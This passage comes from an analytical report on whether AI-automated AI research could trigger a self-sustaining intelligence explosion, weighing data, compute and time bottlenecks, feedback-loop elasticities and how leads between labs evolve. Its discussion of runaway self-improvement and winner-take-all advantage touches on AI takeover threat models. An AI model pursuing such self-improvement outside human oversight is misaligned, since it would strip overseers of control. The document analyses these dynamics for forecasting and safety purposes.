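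Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. By his account, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's newer Qwen3, both open models, have practically identical designs and training methods. He says Qwen3 performs vastly better almost entirely because its training data are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure. Labs now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they pay for practice environments that copy real websites and software. Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large labs. He admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his claim is in theory "just vibes". He proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with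 the same amount of compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The experimenters took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent.

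These results support Millidge, but only for small models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so it benefits more from careful selection than a large model does. Many model improvements were valuable because they allowed much larger training runs without the software failing, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. Joint progress in the experiment was only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual estimate of threefold, so the test probably missed a good part of the labs' progress.

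Even if Millidge is right about the past, AI might be able to improve data as readily as it improves code. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many past data improvements came from work that automated researchers could test by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. But the datasets in the experiment were mostly selections from the same scrape of the web, and selecting from it again can bring only limited gains. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. For mathematics and coding, labs have found another source of data. A model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and the model learns from those that succeed. This is much harder in biology, where the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

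Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) grants that a large fraction of measured efficiency gains may come from better data, and that such gains will get harder to achieve. Labs now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and on software that people have already built. Once AI does better research than those experts, it can no longer improve by copying them and has to construct better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks AI can do this, partly because setting and checking a hard problem is easier than solving it.

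If AI invents a replacement for a current technique, the next model may also be worse at using it than at using the old one. Models use today's techniques well because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them, and a new technique starts with none of this material. AI can write it, but that takes time and compute.

Forethought argues that these data problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from speeding up. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If they each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the last. This holds only if the problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If the first step took 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months, with no acceleration. Forethought expects the proportion to stay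 roughly constant because AI will lack human experts and human-written material to draw on at every step. Nobody has yet seen whether it stays constant well beyond the best human level.

Forethought's confidence also applies only after AI matches human researchers. It thinks data bottlenecks might significantly delay that point, because there is plenty of data on coding but much less on skills such as good research judgement. Labs in 2026 have not reached that point, so by Forethought's reasoning, data could still hold them back.

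### Long training runs and tasks that resist automation

Some parts of AI research take a long time however quickly people or agents work. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Suppose a lab needs three months of research and three months of training for each new model. If the research goes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, so the lab produces models 1.8 times as often.

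A lab can get around this by improving a model it has already trained, either by training it further on particular skills or by giving it better tools. It can also use a more efficient training method to reach the same capability sooner, although a lab that wants the best possible model will be tempted to use the efficiency gain for a bigger training run instead. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

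Tasks that AI cannot do impose a similar limit. By Amdahl's law, research can go ten times faster only if AI removes at least 90 per cent of the original working time. For research to go twenty times faster, AI must also remove half of the remaining 10 per cent. The last few tasks therefore have a large effect on overall speed, and people at the labs still choose the research questions and review much of what agents produce.

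How quickly the remaining human share shrinks matters as much as its size. If it falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent in a year, the maximum speedup doubles from 5 times to 10 times. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an intelligence explosion, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The model shows what could happen in principle, but there are no good data yet on which research tasks will take longest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

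### Gains that appear only at large scale

Faster research might also yield less progress than expected because many of the best algorithms are useful only with a lot of compute. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (2025) found that a few such algorithms account for most of the last decade's efficiency gains in pretraining. Their summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports that most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that did not depend on scale. Together, these gains came to less than a tenfold improvement, and less than 10 per cent of the total.

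The main example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the figures from the MIT paper. In a tiny training run of about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the Transformer needed about 1/6 as much compute as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. At 10^17 operations it needed 1/28 as much, and at the size of the run that introduced it in 2017, the extrapolated figure is 1/91. Someone who kept comparing Transformers with LSTMs as training runs grew would see steady algorithmic progress, although much of it would come from using one invention with more compute.

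Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as the industry increased its training compute, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months. Most of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

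Forethought thinks the true dependence on scale could be stronger still. The MIT group treated mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word, as a twofold gain at any scale. Two other papers found that its benefit grows with compute, with estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. It is much less certain whether the benefit of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts, also grows with compute. Reinforcement learning has driven many recent gains and seems to work poorly on small models, but nobody has measured its benefit at different scales in the same way.

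If these results hold in the future, a lab that automated its research but could not add compute would find improvements at perhaps half the historical rate for the same effort. Forethought expects data problems to be manageable, but wrote in September 2026 that this limit on compute could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they had the compute for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do. Forethought adds that the next increase in compute might make unusually many new algorithms worthwhile, in which case automated researchers would find more than the past suggests. There is little evidence yet for either possibility, and past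 measurements suggest that progress would be slower at fixed compute.

### Why gains may come in spurts

AI helps with some parts of building a model more than others. Agents do best where a program can quickly check whether a change worked, such as making existing code run faster. They have a harder time designing new networks, because testing whether a design is better may take an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up while AI improves the easy parts and then slows when the remaining parts become the limit.

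Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55 per cent of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if that process became free, the gain would only be twofold. The processes that AI can improve may also have limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, further work can at most double its speed.

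Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot quickly picks everything within its reach, after which a second robot of the same kind is of little use. People are slower but can reach the higher branches. In an online summary, *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, they write that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work before they stopped making progress.

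METR tested something close to this in July 2026. It had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply than that, but its progress roughly levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while people went on finding improvements. This result comes from a single run on a problem that people had already worked on extensively, so the exact point where progress levelled off means little, but the overall pattern is the one the apple-picking model predicts.

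Under this model, an impressive result from an agent can be a poor guide to later progress. An agent that does a month's work in a day on code that no agent has touched will not do another month's work the next day. To get further, the lab needs a stronger AI model or better software around it. Each new AI model can bring another jump, and if such models come often enough, the jumps may add up to steady fast progress. Otherwise, the lab gets a brief burst of easy improvements each time and spends the rest of the cycle on problems that its agents cannot solve.

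### Has progress sped up?

All of these bottlenecks could exist and still be too weak to matter. One way to find out is to look at how fast the models have improved. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year, and has kept roughly that pace since. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year using data up to September 2026, and the rise from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 works out to about 16 points a year.

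The timing does not fit well with the idea that coding agents have already transformed progress. The index began rising faster in 2024, before the agents that now write most of Anthropic's code existed. As those agents took over the work in 2025 and early 2026, the index kept rising at about the same rate. Research done in the summer of 2026 may only reach models released months later, and the index leaves out models that a lab has not let anyone test. But a large effect in 2025 should be visible by now.

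But a steady trend does not prove that AI contributed nothing, because other inputs were changing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. More chips and more people would have produced better models even if nobody had used an AI agent.

They estimate that each doubling of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. A rise of 15 points a year therefore requires effective compute to grow tenfold. A lab could achieve this with 3.3 times the training compute and the usual threefold gain in efficiency, without any acceleration in its research. Another lab could achieve the same rise with only twice the compute if AI helped it raise efficiency fivefold. Since 2024 the labs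 have published little about how much compute they use for training, so outsiders cannot tell from the score which case is closer to the truth.

We also don't know what would have happened without AI. If improvements were getting harder to find, agents might have kept the trend from slowing. A faster trend would not prove that AI was responsible either, because a lab that buys many more chips should also speed up.

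Anthropic's criterion is met only if the pace of AI progress doubles for a sustained period and AI is the cause. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's September 2026 report on the model's capabilities and risks, finds no such acceleration. This is a demanding standard. If algorithms account for about half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. A lab could fall short of the criterion and still be gaining a useful advantage from its models.

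Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026. This need not contradict the system card, because a few fast months are not yet a sustained acceleration, and progress could have sped up without AI being the whole cause. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is independent evidence that the company sped up. But it does not show how much of the change came from Claude and how much from additional chips and staff, or whether it will last.

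The gap between extra activity and extra output is easier to see in ordinary software development, where researchers can count both. In research described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law would give the 30 per cent rise in releases if coding were about 36 per cent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times faster, with everything else unchanged. The real explanation is probably messier, since 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may have gone into larger releases. Frontier labs may also turn more of their extra code into progress than these developers did, because a better training method that works in a lab's own tests can go straight into the next model without customers having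 to notice it first.

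## Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

Even if a lab copes with its shortages of compute, data and time well enough for each model to help build a better one, its progress can either speed up or die away, depending on whether each round of improvement comes faster or slower than the last. Economists can state the exact condition for speeding up, but nobody can yet measure all the quantities in it.

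### The condition

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another while everything else stays the same. If 1 per cent more fertiliser gives 0.3 per cent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a chain of elasticities. Higher algorithmic efficiency lets a lab train a more capable model with the same compute. A more capable model adds to the lab's research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and experimental compute. More research effort produces new algorithms, which raise efficiency again.

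Past discoveries also affect new ones directly. They can make the next discovery easier by providing tools, or harder because researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Let "new progress" mean the amount by which efficiency rises in a month, and define four elasticities:

- *d*: new progress to the efficiency already reached, leaving AI's help aside
- *e*: new progress to research effort
- *m*: research effort to model capability
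- *c*: model capability to efficiency

When efficiency rises by 1 per cent, new progress changes by *d* per cent directly and by *e* × *m* × *c* per cent through the better model. The growth rate is new progress divided by efficiency, so it rises only if new progress increases by more than 1 per cent:

*d* + *e* × *m* × *c* > 1

If *d* is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

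*e*/(1 − *d*) × *m* × *c* > 1

The first factor, *e*/(1 − *d*), is the return to research effort, *r*. Outsiders can estimate *r* without knowing *e* or *d*, because it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. If *r* × *m* × *c* is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of staff and chips. If the product is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if it is below 1, growth slows unless the lab keeps adding staff and chips.

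### The numbers for 2026

To calculate *r*, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples each year, because the number of staff at frontier labs and the world's stock of AI chips have both been roughly tripling. This makes *r* equal to 1.

For *c*, they use 6.5, which comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. With this value, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the ECI. They assume that more efficient algorithms improve a model as much as an equal increase in compute would.

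There is almost no evidence on *m*, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With *r* at 1 and *c* at 6.5, *m* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

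"Does Keeping the Best AI Model In-House Let One Lab Pull Away From the Rest?" makes a rough estimate of how much productivity rises with each point a model gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over 16 points, it rose by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9 per cent. At that rate, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of only about 0.56 per cent, so the loop would not sustain itself.

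The true average for the period was probably below 9 per cent. The fourfold uplift comes from the staff's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely too high. It covers only people's output, but research effort includes experimental compute, which a better coding agent does not increase. The calculation also combines an uplift reported for Mythos Preview with the ECI score of Opus 4.8.

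The correction for compute could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, and labour and compute are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements (σ = 1), a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Spread over 16 points, that is about 3 per cent per point, a fifth of the threshold for the loop to sustain itself. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true productivity gain would be 2.7-fold instead of fourfold, and the figure would fall to 2 per cent per point, about a seventh of the threshold. Both results fall within the range given by Ramez Naam, who argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

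But the recent rate may be higher than the average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent per point (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), which is above the threshold.

The newest self-reports are compatible with a rate above or below the one the loop needs to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported about twice as much uplift from its best internal model in October 2026 as from Mythos 5 a few months before, but the gap between the two models on the ECI is unclear. If the gap is 5 points, about four months of progress at the usual pace, uplift rose 15 per cent per point. If Anthropic was improving twice as fast as usual, as METR estimates, the gap would be 10 points and the rate 7 per cent. Both figures depend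 on informal polls, and neither accounts for the share of research effort that comes from compute.

The value of *r* is also uncertain, because estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The table shows how much this matters if research effort triples every year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | *r* | Research effort needed per extra ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
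| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho at Epoch AI and covers every stage of building a model, including work after pretraining. If it is right, 9 per cent per point would already be enough for the loop to sustain itself. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, covers small-scale pretraining. It deserves some weight because self-sustaining acceleration has to work without growth in training compute, and many past efficiency gains appeared only when labs trained larger models.

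Fast growth in the use of AI agents could raise the threshold. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute grew 100-fold in six months. Suppose coding inference made up 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, while everything else tripled each year. Research effort would then grow about 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency still only tripled, *r* would fall to 0.73, and each ECI point would have to add 21 per cent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless keep *r* at 1. They do not know what share of research spending goes to inference but think it is probably still low. Their estimate that efficiency triples each year also dates from 2024, before the surge in coding agents, so efficiency may now be growing faster too.

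In this model, a feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up a lab's progress, but the rate eventually becomes constant. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56 per cent, and the lab keeps adding staff and chips at the usual rate, algorithmic progress settles at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times its pace without feedback. At 3 per cent per ECI point, it settles at only about 1.2 times that pace.

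### Diminishing returns

Ideas get harder to find in many fields. Chan and colleagues cite 2020 research by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. An automated research workforce would face the same problem, but it would also grow as AI became more efficient.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how the two effects work against each other. In its example, AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and each system writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the systems become twice as efficient, so twice as many can run on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and 1.5 times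 as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI systems at work | Papers needed (×3) | Months | Papers needed (×1.5) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce grows faster, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling required exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months.

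Forethought measures the balance with *r*, which here is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. Once AI does all the research, each doubling takes about 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even then, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares that to the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware together, so a slowing loop could still produce a year of fast progress.

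Estimates of *r* for software range from below 1 to well above it. Forethought reports Epoch AI's central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. It considers image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI, but the plausible range for that estimate is 0.8 to 2.4.

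Forethought's own best guess is 1 to 4, partly because these estimates miss many gains in capability. It lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a lab that cannot add hardware, since researchers made the past gains while computing power was growing fast. Progress could either slow or accelerate within that lower range. Forethought still concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all the research, if people do not intervene.

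Ho and Whitfill (2025) obtained central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield. If they drew a subfield's boundaries too narrowly or too broadly, they could have mismeasured how fast effort grew, and their estimate of *r* could be too high or too low.

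### What would happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to forecast how progress would change once AI systems do all AI research. They assume that the effective number of automated researchers rises in proportion to software quality. For example, if software becomes twice as efficient to run, twice as many automated researchers can run on the same chips. Under this assumption, *m* × *c* equals 1, so progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1.

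Averaged over the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's estimates are 1.40 for *e* and 1.01 for 1 − *d*, which gives an *r* of about 1.4. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. A tenfold increase in pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

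This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself. Their estimates of how much better models help a research process that still depends on people give an *m* × *c* of 0.56 or less. Chan and colleagues describe a later stage, when *m* × *c* has risen to 1. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation and agree that the gains have not yet reached that threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

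The two papers also measure research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as well as labour, whereas Chan and colleagues count only labour. With *r* at 1, as in the first paper, even full automation would produce only steady exponential growth. The acceleration in the second paper therefore depends on both the higher estimates of *r* and the assumption that AI replaces every researcher.

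The forecast of 17 months is sensitive to the value of *e*. An *e* of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume *e* is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. If *e* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.4, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. If 1 − *d* stayed at 1.01 instead, *r* would be just under 1 and progress would not accelerate.

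The forecast also leaves out shortages of experimental compute and data, and this omission would make it too optimistic. But it could also be too pessimistic, because it starts from today's pace and full automation could first bring a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute alone could support the equivalent of at least 2 million top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as current ones.

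Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include that jump. They imagine that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reviews. Their simulation draws on three uncertain quantities:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
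- The value of *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjustments for limited compute and for AI becoming smarter.
- Software can become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient (10^6 to 10^16) before it reaches its limits. At the recent pace of overall AI progress, that is 6 to 16 years' worth.

Davidson and Houlden use these ranges to estimate how much progress a lab could fit into a short period.

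| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of achieving it within a year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities apply only after full automation. The years refer to total AI progress, about half of which has come from extra compute, so matching three years of it through software alone requires six years of software progress. At the median initial speed-up of 8, that would take nine months even if progress never accelerated further. Much of the 60 per cent chance therefore comes from the initial speed-up and does not depend on a self-sustaining loop. Ten years of progress in one year would usually require *r* to stay high and the limits of software to be far away.

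Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They are least sure about how far software can improve. They also assume that σ is 1, so more labour can partly make up for a fixed amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu's data do not show whether this assumption is true.

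Forecasters who also had to consider whether automation would happen were more cautious. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave an 8 per cent chance.

### Linking software to hardware

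AI could also improve chips, which would allow labs to run more AI researchers and more experiments. Two loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately could then sustain themselves together. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a general theory by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which tracks how much progress in each field adds to progress in every other.

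Suppose there are only two fields, software and hardware. A 1 per cent improvement in software raises new software progress by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware raises new hardware progress by 0.7 per cent, so the two fall short of 1 by 0.2 and 0.3. Improvements in each field also raise progress in the other, and the combined system accelerates if the product of these two cross-effects exceeds the product of the shortfalls, which is 0.06. If a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises new progress in the other by 0.3 per cent, the product is 0.09 and both accelerate. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates of the cross-effects.

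This makes it easier to satisfy the condition, but the combined loop would be much slower than one that runs through software alone. A lab can use a better model almost immediately, whereas a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used. Higher revenue could also strengthen the loop by paying for more compute, but that takes time too.

### How long each generation takes

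In Chan and colleagues' model, the ninth doubling ends after about 17 months, and the next takes 12 days. If this pattern continued, software quality would reach infinity after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect that, since hardware speed is limited and researchers must solve some problems in sequence. The forecast may stop being realistic well before it reaches infinity, because training runs take months.

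*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this problem mathematically. A lab has to develop a new system before it can use it, but most models of an intelligence explosion treat progress as continuous, so that each improvement helps with further research at once. Ord calls the time needed to complete one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement in each generation.

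Generation times must also shrink quickly enough. If the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 48 months. If the *n*th generation instead takes 24/*n* months (24, 12, 8, 6 and so on), the times still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. Forethought argued in a 2025 paper that AI progress could become extremely fast as long as each training run was somewhat shorter than the one before. Ord's result shows that this would not be enough for an explosion in the strict sense of reaching infinity in a finite time.

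Infinite growth is a very demanding standard, and Ord's argument does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Progress is still faster than exponential if each generation takes the same time but brings a larger percentage gain than the last. For example, a capability measure might grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Ord considers this pattern the default outcome when the gains grow fast enough but generation times cannot fall to zero.

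Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human researchers and accelerate as AI shortened each generation. Once generations could not get much shorter, progress would settle into steady exponential growth, faster than before. Later it would level off as AI approached some limit. Even without further acceleration, progress at ten times the human pace would bring a decade's worth of advances every year.

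This also limits what a calculation like the one by Cunningham and colleagues can predict. A lab might find *r* × *m* × *c* is above 1 this year, but it could fall below 1 as the easy improvements run out or generation times reach their minimum. It could also be below 1 now and rise later. Ord treats such measurements as limited evidence and suggests that labs also report how long their generations take.

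### Which abilities would accelerate

The loop depends only on capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. AI could get much better at easily checked work, such as improving training code, while progress elsewhere stays slow. They consider faster progress in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term. That progress could still lead to a discovery, such as a method that learns from far less data, that later improves broad capabilities too.

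Many models of an intelligence explosion do not measure intelligence directly. Ord points out that if AI software becomes more efficient, a lab can run more copies of the same AI researcher without any copy becoming smarter, which he calls a "labour explosion". He thinks such models may underestimate what would happen, because the lab could also use some of those copies to make AI smarter. But Chan and colleagues note that many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher. If so, the increase in useful research effort would depend on whether the lab's AI was getting smarter or only cheaper to run.

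## What happens to a lead when several labs run the same loop

A feedback loop can greatly speed up one lab's progress without increasing its lead, because rivals can run the same loop. A lead can be measured in time or in capability, and acceleration affects the two measures differently. The time lead is how many months the follower takes to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's at a given moment.

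### The same loop, four months apart

Suppose two labs follow the same growth law, so that at any given capability, either would make the same progress in the next month. One starts four months after the other. When the leader builds an internal model that doubles its research speed, the follower builds an equally good one four months later and speeds up by the same amount. If *A*(*t*) is the leader's algorithmic efficiency in month *t*, the follower's is *A*(*t* − 4). The time lead stays at four months however strong the loop is.

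The capability gap depends on how efficiency grows. Ord discusses a common family of growth laws, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where a larger *p* means stronger feedback. The table shows the ratio of the leader's algorithmic efficiency to the follower's under three of these laws, starting from 1.44 in each case.

| Growth of efficiency | Now | After 6 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (*p* = ½) | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
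| Exponential (*p* = 1) | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Faster than exponential (*p* = 2) | 1.44 | 2.33 | 5.00 |

In the last row, the leader's efficiency would reach infinity after nine months, so the law must stop holding before then. If neither lab can pass a certain ceiling, the gap closes, because the leader stops there and the follower arrives four months later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that under fairly general conditions a loop stops amplifying itself as a lab nears such a ceiling, although a new kind of model could raise the ceiling and restart the amplification.

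These results are for the ratio between the labs' efficiencies. In the first row, the absolute difference in efficiency grows by about a third over the eight months even though the ratio falls. The ratio is the better measure here because a constant ratio means a roughly constant gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

At the usual estimate that efficiency triples every year, a four-month lead is a 1.44-fold efficiency gap (3^(1/3)). If both labs made progress ten times as fast, the same four months would be a gap of about 39-fold (3^(10/3)). Cunningham and colleagues equate each doubling of efficiency with 4.5 ECI points, so the gap would grow from about 2.4 points to about 24. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is only 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. But the gap grows only while the labs are speeding up, and it stays at 39-fold once both settle at the faster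 pace.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a less extreme scenario in which a lab starts with 10 million AI workers and makes three years of progress in one. At the end of that year, more efficient algorithms would let the lab run about 270 million on the same chips. A rival four months behind on the same path would then have 90 million, a third as many.

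Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. The gap would widen for as long as growth accelerates, but that doesn't imply that the rival would fall more months behind. The danger would have to come from what the leading lab could do with a large capability advantage during those few months.

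The derivation also has a hidden assumption. The time lead stays at four months only if the follower is four months behind in staff and chips as well as in algorithms. Two labs with similar funding would have similar resources on the same date, so the follower would reach the leader's old capability with more chips than the leader had then, and would get through the next stage faster. Suppose both labs triple their staff and chips every year, and progress at any given capability is proportional to these inputs. The leader's head start is then a fixed amount of research work, which each lab can do about three times as fast a year later. After that year, a four-month lead shrinks to a little over one month, even if the follower copies nothing.

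### What makes the time lead grow or shrink

A leader can extend its lead in time only if it has something that the follower will not also have a few months later. Compute is the most obvious candidate. Economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much time it saves. The paper models labs that have already automated machine-learning engineering and are working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab at full speed needs 18 months, and one with half as much compute for research needs 22.1 months, about four months longer. By the same formula, a lab with a tenth of the compute would need 33 months, 15 months longer than the lab at full speed.

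These delays are short for such large differences in compute because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress and that every lab's compute doubles every six months. The formula also leaves out anything a slower lab might learn from a faster one.

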